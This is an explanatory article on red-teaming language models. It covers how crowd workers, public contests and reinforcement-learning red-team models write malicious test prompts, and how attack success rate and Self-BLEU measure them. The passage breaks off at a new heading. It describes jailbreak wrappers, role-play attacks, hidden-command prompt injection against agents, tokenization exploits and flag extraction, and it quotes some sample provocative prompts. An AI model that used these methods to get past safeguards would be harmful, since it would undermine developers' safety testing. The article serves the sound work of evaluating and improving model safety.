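# Writing malicious test instructions for language models: crowd workers and simulated users

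## Red-team instructions and how they test a model

Red teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful text, so that its developers can find and correct failures before the public encounters them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and who can adapt their tests to the system, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. Developers want to avoid early public failures like that of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for this kind. Developers now send a model large sets of hostile requests before release. People or another language model can write these requests,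 and the choice affects which failures the test can find.

### The test loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure. A writer produces an instruction, x. The target model, the one being tested, answers with a text, y. A judge then reads both and gives a verdict, r(x, y), on whether the answer is harmful. In the paper's first large run, a language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies judged the answers. It flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, as failures. The procedure uses only the target's input and output text, so testers can send the same x to any model, including one whose owner keeps its inner workings secret.

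The judge needs the instruction x as well as the reply y, because a reply such as "Yes, all of them" is innocent after one question and vile after another. Perez and colleagues got poor accuracy from classifiers that ignored the preceding dialogue. For a few harms, the judge can be a short program, such as one that checks whether a reply contains a social security number. Usually the judge is a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and these often disagree. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the judge that testers use from an ideal judge, whose verdicts testers want but cannot observe. The ideal judge's verdict is the one an expert would reach by applying a precise statement of what counts as harm.

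### What counts as a red-team instruction

In their survey *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) define red-team attacks as malicious instructions representative of common user queries. A red-team instruction is a request, written for a test, that a malicious user might plausibly send. The survey's running example is one plain sentence asking for help with a weapon. A request for a cruel joke about an ethnic group or for a stranger's home address would also qualify.

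Both parts of the definition matter, starting with "malicious". Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that some asked for nothing a provider forbids, such as an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers those two has done nothing wrong, but the test counts its answers as failures.

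"Representative" excludes the nonsense strings that automated search often produces. Such a search changes an input piece by piece and keeps whatever makes a harmful reply more likely. Perez and colleagues ask instead for well-formed natural language, because a test should represent failures that users may encounter. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) likewise treat machine-found strings as a different kind of attack, since people often cannot make sense of them. Such a string may well reveal a real weakness, but it is poor evidence of how a model responds when an angry customer types a sentence.

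A jailbreak is a rewording or wrapper that testers add to a request to get it past a model's refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′ = τ(P). Sending the request unchanged is the special case in which τ changes nothing. The notation separates what the user wants from how the user disguises it. This matters for coverage, the share of possible harms, users and phrasings that a test set samples, because a thousand disguised versions of one request are all attempts to get the same thing.

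Dong and colleagues held that plain instructions work against models without safety training but are ineffective against models that have it, so testers often need to add a jailbreak. That now looks too strong, because single harmful requests still draw some harmful replies. In tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1, about one in nineteen such requests drew a reply graded as harmful when the model ran without a system prompt (standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation). Anthropic grades strictly here, and many of the flagged replies discouraged the act they described.

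### Two kinds of writer

Dong and colleagues divide red teaming by who writes the instructions. In human red teaming, researchers collect instructions from crowd workers, people they recruit through online platforms and pay by the task or hour. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. They published 38,961 attacks. Each attack is a conversation, usually of one to four turns, so an "instruction" in such a dataset may span several messages.

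In model red teaming, a second language model, the red-team model, imitates those people. Researchers either prompt an existing model to do this or train it further to write instructions that succeed. The main reason to use a model is cost. Perez and colleagues argue that the expense of human writing limits both the number and the diversity of tests. They are plainly right about the number, but I am less certain about diversity, because half a million questions from one model may still be variations on a few themes.

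Developers use both crowd workers and simulated users. Anthropic engages crowd workers for adversarial testing. For longer conversations, its policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics, and a Claude model writes the user's side from that specification. A model in this role is called a user simulator. Both crowd workers and simulators work from a brief, the text that tells a red-teamer what to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly change which risks a test covers.

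### What a finished set is for

Red-team instructions are most directly used to measure one model, but the same set can also compare models. Anthropic's set of single harmful requests spans 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, and Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 96.34%. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, so a set with fewer of those would have made the two models look closer. On the company's consumer site, where a system prompt applies, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5, at 99.53% to 98.54%. The results therefore depend on a model's settings as well as the model itself. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly reported that GPT‑6 Astra responds more safely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from real use and from adversarial human red-teaming.

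Sets of red-team instructions also supply training data. At each turn, Ganguli and colleagues showed the crowd worker two candidate replies and asked which was more harmful. They used these choices to train a model to score replies for harmlessness. They used the scores both to pick the least harmful of sixteen drafts and as the reward in further training of the assistant.

Malicious requests alone are not enough for any of these uses, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic therefore also runs a matching set of sensitive but legitimate requests across the same 16 areas. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on the consumer site.

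### Four harm areas

Dong and colleagues sort the topics of public test sets into four areas. Toxicity covers offensive language as well as hacking and other crime. Discrimination covers bias against marginalised groups, including on the basis of gender, race, age and health. Privacy covers the protection of personal information and property. Misinformation covers incorrect or misleading statements by the model.

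The first area awkwardly combines harms that work in quite different ways, such as insults and practical help with fraud. A dataset can have many examples of one and none of the other and still earn the label "toxicity", which twelve of the thirteen datasets in the survey's table carry. Anthropic's 16 areas are much narrower. Saying that a dataset "covers" an area means little unless the reader knows how broad the area is.

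### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of red-team instructions that draw a reply the judge calls harmful. If r(x, y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then for n instructions

ASR = (1/n) × [r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(xₙ, yₙ)].

Anthropic's harmless response rate is the same quantity seen from the other side, so 94.67% harmless corresponds to an ASR of 5.33%.

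The formula assumes one reply per instruction, but many studies sample more than one. Language models answer with some randomness, so if an instruction draws a harmful reply with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1% and K at 392, the number of replies one published study sampled for each prompt, that chance is 98%. For the 160 prompts mentioned above, the original study reported an ASR of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat, using a single reply to each unaltered prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled fifty replies to each prompt at a high randomness setting and counted any harmful reply as a success. This gave an ASR of 0.83 without a jailbreak or any retraining of the model.

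Reports of an attack success rate (ASR) should include the number of attempts. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated red teaming in which the red-team model writes as different personas (short descriptions of people), gives both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of rounds with at least one success.

Errors by the judge distort the score too, and the distortion is worst where failures are rare. Let α be the true rate of harmful replies, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected score, as Chouldechova and colleagues derive it, is

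expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The expected attack success rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false alarms. Two equally safe models can also get different scores if the judge misclassifies one model's replies more often.

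### Self-BLEU

ASR does not measure how similar the instructions are to one another, so many studies use Self-BLEU for that. BLEU was originally a score for machine translation, and it measures how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. In *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) adapted it to score each text in a collection against all the others and average the results. Scores range from 0 for a collection with no overlap to 1 for a collection of identical sentences (*Intent Factored Generation*, 2025), so a higher score means a more repetitive set.

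Self-BLEU measures repeated wording, so it reflects variety of subject only indirectly. "How do I insult my boss?" and "How do I insult my neighbour?" share five of their six words, an overlap of 0.83 if one counts single words. "What would really upset the person who manages me?" shares no words with the first question, yet the request is nearly the same. More elaborate measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) cautions that spreading attacks out by embedding does not necessarily vary their style or category of risk.

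Studies differ in how they compute Self-BLEU. Perez and colleagues compare each question with a sample of 1,000 others and take the highest overlap. *PersonaTeaming* counts only single words and subtracts the result from one, so a higher figure in that paper means more variety. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Difficulty and diversity

A set of test instructions can have a high attack success rate (ASR) and still expose only one fault. Suppose one tester finds a question that the target model answers badly and rewords it 100 times. Forty of the rewordings draw a harmful reply, so the ASR is 40%, but all forty successes come from the same fault, and the set finds nothing more once the developers fix it. A second tester writes 100 questions on different topics, and four draw a harmful reply. The ASR is only 4%, but those four successes can expose four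 faults if each has a different cause.

The second set also has a weakness, because it tries each question in only one wording. If every fault appeared in 40% of wordings, as the first tester's did, four hits would suggest about ten faulty questions among the hundred, six of which went unnoticed. A tester would find those six by rewording the questions, and developers would check that a repair holds in the same way.

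Real red-team models have produced almost exactly these two rates. When Perez and colleagues prompted a model for questions, 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew. The most aggressive version drew them more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had settled on asking what someone would do if nobody could see them. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found the same pattern with newer models. As a red-team model's success rate rose during training, the variety of its attacks fell to about 62% of its starting level.

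Perez and colleagues call a test's likelihood of drawing a harmful reply its difficulty. They consider diverse tests useful for coverage and difficult ones useful for imitating determined adversaries. A report should give figures for both diversity and difficulty, because with only one, readers couldn't tell the first tester's set from the second's. Diversity matters just as much when a test finds nothing, since a clean result is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of request the testers sent. Some studies also count the faults themselves. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories the attacks reached and the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, a measure that would count forty rewordings of one question as one vulnerability.

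## Instructions collected from crowd workers

Crowd workers tend to write what their brief and pay encourage, so a dataset's variety depends heavily on how researchers set up the task. Two research groups have described the task in enough detail to show how this happens.

### The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked crowd workers to converse naturally with a chatbot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. The Facebook researchers wanted conversations for training and testing safer chatbots, and named the collection Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Each conversation ran to 14 turns, with the worker going first. After every reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, estimated how many people would object: almost nobody, fewer than 10%, fewer than half, or more than half. Workers were therefore guessing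 at public opinion instead of reporting their own taste, although each guess still relied on one person's sense of what others think. Three other workers then checked the labels.

The set contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. Annotators labelled about 40% of the messages offensive, and the workers had written two thirds of those. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of inoffensive ones, so the easiest way for workers to get a hateful reply was to write something hateful first. Conversations like these are a good test of whether a chatbot joins in with abuse, but a weaker test of how it treats somebody who asks a polite question with a bad purpose.

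A separate group of workers sorted the offensive messages into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensive language. These categories did not cover privacy or misinformation. Xu and colleagues used the data set to train a filter that changes the subject when either side says something unsafe. On held-out conversations from the same job, human judges accepted 94.4% of replies with this filter, 87.2% with an earlier filter and 55% with none. The new filter had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the same kind of attack.

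Google gave its workers a similar job for the dialogue model LaMDA. The workers' instructions, reproduced in *LaMDA* (2022), were to be "as creatively provocative as possible". They were to stop after five exchanges if the model had already given an unsafe reply, and after ten if it had not. Such a rule saves money, but workers often stop soon after finding a weakness instead of exploring it.

### An open brief and two replies per turn

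Ganguli and colleagues provide the fullest public record of a crowd-written set. They collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, and published the conversations along with the brief, the interface and the pay rates.

Workers first read a warning about upsetting content and agreed to the terms. The brief asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a few example topics, but let them choose their own. It also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before starting, they wrote a short description of their plan. The researchers asked for four turns but did not enforce the number. At each turn, workers chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). One paid task consisted of five such conversations, typically each on a different topic.

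Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" in their brief. They considered the idea too complex and subjective, and let the workers decide what counted as harmful. Xu and colleagues' brief, by contrast, lists categories of harm and defines each, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods.

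Showing workers two replies gave them twice as many chances to catch a failure, so their success rates will make the model look worse than rates from a test that draws a single reply.

The system assigned each worker a target model at random without revealing which one. The targets came in three sizes and four types: a plain language model, one that had example conversations to imitate, and two that used workers' earlier choices, one to pick the least harmful of sixteen drafts and the other for reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) target the largest model that imitated examples, because the researchers needed the comparisons from those attacks as training data.

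### Who wrote the attacks

Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task and could finish at least two tasks an hour. They could therefore earn at least $15 to $19 an hour, which was at or above California's minimum wage at the time. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

Only 115 workers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Hispanic. None was under 25, and nearly two thirds had a degree, about twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether workers from different backgrounds attacked the models differently.

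About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so even a representative group of workers would not have produced a representative set of attacks. Those 50 wrote more than 600 attacks each on average, compared with fewer than 30 for each of the others. Nobody knows whether they answered the survey. Some workers were also much better at the job than others. Ganguli and colleagues reran their comparison of the target models with a statistical adjustment for each worker's ability, and the main results held. The concentration therefore has little effect on the ranking of models, but it limits the range of attacks more, since most of them came from the same 50 people.

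Some crowd workers used very little imagination. Ganguli and colleagues found workers filling in a template that asked for an insulting term for some group, starting with some letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, that template would produce 520 attacks. The researchers attributed this to Mechanical Turk paying by the task, which means workers earn more by finishing more tasks. Workers received no extra pay for spending time on a new kind of misuse instead of changing a letter.

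### What the attacks were about

To find out what the workers had asked for, Ganguli and colleagues hired Upwork freelancers to review 1,000 attacks, just under 3% of the set. Three reviewers read each conversation and gave it up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers had compiled the tags from published lists of harms, companies' moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations.

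The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Requests for help with non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded more often than attacks of the other four kinds, perhaps because they were subtler. Reviewers often used the tag "Other", so the 20 topics did not cover everything the workers had tried.

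The researchers also used a computer to map the whole set, placing conversations with similar meanings close together, and then read the clusters. They found topics that a small sample could easily miss, including a few clever attempts to obtain misinformation and a group of attacks about animal abuse. Another cluster held 916 attempts to obtain personal data, about 2.4% of all attacks. The researchers checked some of the addresses that the models had supplied, and these appeared to be invented. Other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to verify. As a precaution, before publishing the set, the researchers removed every conversation in which an automated filter detected possible personal data. The public version therefore lacks some of the most relevant examples for testing privacy, which was already a small part of the set.

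### Disagreement over success

Workers judged about 35% of their own attacks successful. The reviewers rated the same sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale, and their verdicts often differed. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and Pₑ is the share who would agree if they rated at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa among the worker who wrote the attack and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and the rest as failure. It reached at most 0.55 when they left out the worker who wrote the attack.

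If raters call 35% of attacks successful, two of them would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 then means that they actually agree about 77% of the time and give opposite verdicts on nearly one attack in four. Xu and colleagues found similar agreement among their annotators on a related measure, with scores of 0.53 on whether a message was offensive and 0.41 on what type of offence it contained.

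Averaging over thousands of attacks largely removes random disagreements but not a shared bias. Agreement improved a little without the original workers, which suggests that they applied a somewhat different standard, perhaps because they judged replies against what they had hoped to get. Some workers asked for help making weapons or illegal drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a working answer from a confident but useless one. Adding reviewers who lack the relevant expertise would not solve that problem.

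### What open-ended collection finds and misses

Because people can change tactics when a model resists, Ganguli and colleagues got a result from crowd workers that a fixed test had missed. They had previously found that giving a model example conversations to imitate made it considerably less toxic on a standard list of prompts. Against crowd workers, the same measure made no discernible difference. The researchers suggest that the prompts on the list were less adversarial than people are in conversation. Models trained by reinforcement learning, however, became harder to attack as they grew larger. Models that kept the least harmful of sixteen replies were the hardest to attack at any size, though often by being evasive.

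Even with nearly 39,000 attacks from the workers, the set had gaps. The researchers saw no attack that asked for a harmful program, such as one that would knock a website offline, although the target models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text. In their own informal tests, the researchers also found that asking a model to play a malevolent character could work, an approach missing from the published set.

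Ganguli and colleagues chose not to mention code in the brief because they wanted to encourage creativity, but they admit they do not know the right balance between guidance and creativity. They suggest combining open-ended collection with a planned list of attack types. Assigning topics would fill known gaps, while free choice could still turn up attacks that are not on the list.

Covering more topics would not make up for a narrow group of workers. Both datasets come from workers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues warn that their English-only, Western viewpoint will not be enough for other languages and places. They also note that keeping only the test examples on which several checkers agreed can exclude offensive content that only members of a minority would notice.

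### Public events and prize competitions

Public events reach people who might not sign up for piecework. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with language models, according to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. They averaged about eight conversations each, compared with 120 for Ganguli and colleagues' workers. The nonprofit SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states to take part. Having many people hold a few conversations each makes variety more likely, though a hacker conference still attracts a particular kind of person.

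Some organisers have recruited more widely. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a 2024 online exercise that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They argue that such events draw on the diversity of a whole country and bring in norms and values that a company's own team may lack. Enrolment can overstate participation, however. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that only 217 of the 504 people who registered for a ten-day contest in September 2025 took an active part. Organisers can also narrow the group again by selecting for skill, as happened when the 30 highest scorers in the 2024 exercise were chosen for its organisers' next event.

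Singapore's government chose its participants through local institutes instead. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology authority, describes a January 2026 contest for more than 80 experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. They tried to extract hidden information from the same simulated applications in English and in a regional language. Attacks that exploited how a model splits text into small units succeeded in 52.54% of attempts in regional languages and 21.59% in English.

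Prizes and points shape what participants attempt as much as pay does. KQED reported that the 2023 DEF CON contest gave 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. Organisers can use points like these to direct effort towards areas participants would otherwise neglect. Across the contest, 15.5% of conversations succeeded, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024).

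The Singapore contest gave the most points to the first person to extract a hidden piece of text, or "flag", and the flag's value fell as others found it. Flags avoid the disagreements that Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers had, because a participant either submits the right text or does not. They work well for testing leaks of private information but badly for discrimination, where nobody can hide the right answer in advance. For an earlier contest on bias, the organisers had to work with participants to list the top three concerns in each of nine countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

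DEF CON's organisers changed their incentives in 2024. Participants tested a single model, OLMo, and had to report behaviour that significantly departed from its model card, the document that sets out how a model should behave. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad replies, whereas a single bad reply had previously been enough. Human judges read every report. The grand prize went to the best single submission, as its winner, Shea-Blymyer, recounts in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (2024). These rules rewarded finding one well-evidenced flaw more than submitting many rewordings of the same attack.

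Other competitions still reward quantity. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs online red-teaming contests, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes in a month-long challenge against AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. The prize pool was $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes encourages contestants to reuse whatever already works, as piecework did on Mechanical Turk. The prize for a first success counters this incentive because it requires breaking a model that nobody else has broken.

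A later contest on the same platform shows how hard it is to remove the repetition afterwards. Its 464 participants tried to hijack agents by hiding commands in material that the agents would read. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers deleted duplicate attacks on the same model and task. However, their method recognises only exact copies, so an attack with one altered letter counts as new. The 8,648 successful attacks that remained were 12.8% of those submitted for judging but only 3.2% of participants' chats, because participants could practise before submitting. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that participants found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models.

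Contests like these are good at finding difficult attacks, since contestants practise, get immediate feedback and compete with skilled rivals. For the same reasons, their entries are less likely to resemble what an ordinary malicious user would type. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to treating red teaming as a hunt for clever "gotcha" flags and would rather ask what could make a system fail in real use. Some public events also aim to make people aware of how these systems fail and to put communities' concerns at the centre, which success rates don't measure. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends them for this purpose.

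### Workers' wellbeing

Like content moderators, red-teamers read disturbing text, but they also have to think of ways to provoke it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls this skill an "antagonistic imagination" and warns that little empirical research exists on the work's psychological effects. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teaming with other jobs that involve similar interactions. It recommends more secure employment and "de-roling", exercises that help people step out of a hostile role after a session.

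Ganguli and colleagues took advice from professionals who work with harmful online content. Their brief told workers to choose only topics that they could tolerate and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers could preview other people's conversations and skip any of them, and they shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff. The professionals also advised paying for time instead of by quota, because quotas add stress. The researchers managed to do this for the reviewers on Upwork, but their Mechanical Turk workers stayed on piece rates, which also encouraged the use of templates.

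The survey results were reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers rated "upset" 0.31 on average, "ashamed" 0.24 and "attentive" 1.73. Several wrote that they enjoyed the work. But the evidence is thin, with only 49 voluntary responses from 15 reviewers, all in the better-paid and better-supported group. There was no survey before the work started, and people who disliked the job could leave.

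A newer study did measure people before and after red-teaming, and its results are more worrying. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who often face contempt in hiring and dating. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT express stereotypes about them. Distress and negative feelings both rose sharply, on average by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly.

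Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a sense that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and many felt empowered by helping to protect others like them. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of attacking a chatbot from that of spending 45 minutes on a painful subject. It also measured feelings straight after the task, so it does not show how long the distress lasts.

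The participants' experience made their attacks valuable. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to imagine such a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university and then phoning a friend about it. A worker without that experience would be unlikely to think of this scene. The people who are best able to find a stereotype may therefore also be hurt most by the work.

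Kim and colleagues prepared for this by turning away seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, and by having researchers with training in counselling psychology watch the sessions by video. Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38, about $15 to $19 an hour. Afterwards they had a guided breathing exercise, an interview and access to free counselling. The researchers learned of the five troubling reactions through this close contact. Anonymous piecework offers no such contact, and crowd workers often take on similar material with little or no warning, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025).

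## Instructions generated by a language model

Language models repeat themselves when writing malicious instructions, as Mechanical Turk workers did when paid by the piece. A red-team model trained only to succeed reuses whatever works. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly tried to reduce this repetition, with mixed results.

Perez and colleagues established the approach with four methods, all starting from the same list of questions. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, both as the red-team model and, given an introductory text, as the target chatbot. A classifier estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive.

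### Sampling from a one-line prompt

The simplest method needs only a prompt. The researchers gave Gopher the line "List of questions to ask someone:", followed by "1.", and let it continue the list. They kept the text up to the first question mark, discarded anything without one, and repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. Gopher drew each word or part of a word at random from the most likely candidates, which together made up 95% of the probability. The random draw varies the questions, and the cut-off keeps out most nonsense.

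That line does not include a request for provocative questions. Most of the questions were small talk about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, and only 2.3% were offensive in themselves. But 3.7% of all the questions drew an offensive reply. The researchers could change the subject by rewriting the line and looking at a few samples, which typically took minutes. They did this to test for leaks of personal details, for example. Individual questions can be poor, because a fault shows up even if only a few questions among thousands trigger it.

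The researchers then sorted the questions the chatbot had failed into 100 clusters by the words they contained. One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do if it could escape the consequences, such as what it would steal, how it would spend a day without rules, or what it would do if it became invisible. The chatbot tended to go along with the premise. So a question about invisibility, one of many in the plain sample, had already made the chatbot fail.

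### Reusing successful questions as examples

A language model tends to continue a list in the same vein, so provocative examples lead to more provocative questions. In what Perez and colleagues call stochastic few-shot generation, the prompt contains five earlier questions before the model adds its own. The researchers drew these examples at random, favouring questions that had drawn offensive replies. The probability of picking question x, which had received reply y, was

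P(x) ∝ exp(r(x, y) / T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the draw favours high scores, and the researchers used T = 0.1. A question scored 0.9 then has a weight of exp(9), about 8,100, and one scored 0.1 has a weight of exp(1), about 2.7, so the first is about 3,000 times more likely to be picked.

The preference has to be this strong because successes are rare. Suppose 3.7% of the questions succeeded and scored 0.9, and the rest failed and scored 0.1. At T = 0.1, about 99% of the questions picked would be successful. At T = 1, a successful question would be only 2.2 times as likely to be picked as an unsuccessful one, and 92% of the questions picked would still be failures.

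With these examples in the prompt, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to 7.7%, and the questions became only slightly more repetitive. The researchers also tried four temperatures with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher. Its success rate rose from 5.4% at T = 1 to 13.4% at T = 0.001, but the share of questions that were themselves offensive also rose, from 6.8% to 36.1%. Self-BLEU hardly changed, even though the questions had shifted from small talk towards open provocation.

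### Fine-tuning on successes

Unlike examples in a prompt, supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. Perez and colleagues trained Gopher further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, which made it more likely to write similar ones. They used 90% of these questions for training and held back the rest to check the result. They made only one pass through the training questions, to preserve variety and avoid overfitting. The fine-tuned model's questions drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time, only slightly more often than those written with examples in the prompt, and they overlapped more with one another.

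### Reinforcement learning

A fine-tuned model imitates old successes. With reinforcement learning, the red-team model writes new questions, the target answers them, and training makes the questions that earned a high reward more likely. Perez and colleagues started from the fine-tuned model, p₀, and trained a red-team model, p, to maximise expected harm with a penalty for drifting from the start. In simplified form, the objective is

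(1 − α) × E[R(x, y)] − α × KL(p ‖ p₀).

E[R(x, y)] is the average reward over the questions that the model writes and the replies to them. The reward R is −log(1 − r), so a reply with a harm score of 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3 and one with a score of 0.99 gets 4.6. Text without a question mark gets −3. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the starting model's, and is zero if the two are identical. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. The researchers included the penalty to stop the model from repeating a single high-scoring question.

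Their results for the large version of Gopher show success and repetition rising together:

| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 3.7% | 2.3% | 0.42 |
| Successful questions as examples (T = 0.1) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 9.0% | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 0.79 |
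| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 0.84 |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but cut the share of distinct three-word sequences from 60.5% to 23.3%. The version with α = 0.3 was the one that settled on "invisible" questions. Reinforcement learning had filled most of the test with one question from a cluster that the plain sample had already revealed.

### Why optimising for success narrows a set

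Training a red-team model for success alone favours writing only the question that works most often. Suppose the model can write four questions, one that works 50% of the time and three that work 45% of the time. Its success rate is 46.25% if it writes all four equally often and 50% if it writes only the best one. The other three questions are nearly as good, and each might expose a different fault.

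The penalty for drifting softens this effect without removing it. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective above, the model would write each question with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(R(x) × (1 − α) / α),

where R(x) is the question's average reward. This has the same form as the rule for picking examples, with α/(1 − α) as the temperature. Compare a question whose replies always score 0.9 with one whose replies always score 0.1. At α = 0.4, training would multiply the odds in favour of the successful question by 27, and at α = 0.3 by about 168. A modest change in α can therefore turn a varied set into a repetitive one.

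In practice, training can narrow the range of questions further than this optimum requires. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain that once the model finds a few effective questions, training keeps reinforcing them, and the model never tries equally good alternatives. Neither the reward for harm nor the penalty for drifting encourages new questions.

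A low diversity score does not by itself mean that a model has found a powerful attack, because a model can also collapse onto text that doesn't work. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a red-team model to draw toxic text from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. When they rewarded variety within each batch of prompts, 31% of the target's outputs were toxic, compared with under 1% when they sampled it without these prompts. Without this reward, the red-team model wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them succeeded.

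The loss of variety has persisted beyond these early models. Tava took precautions against excessively large training updates and against a bias in how training weights texts of different lengths, which makes the loss easier to interpret. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the defending model during training, so that it could learn to resist earlier attacks, delayed the narrowing, but the difference had disappeared by the 24th iteration.

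### Rewarding novelty

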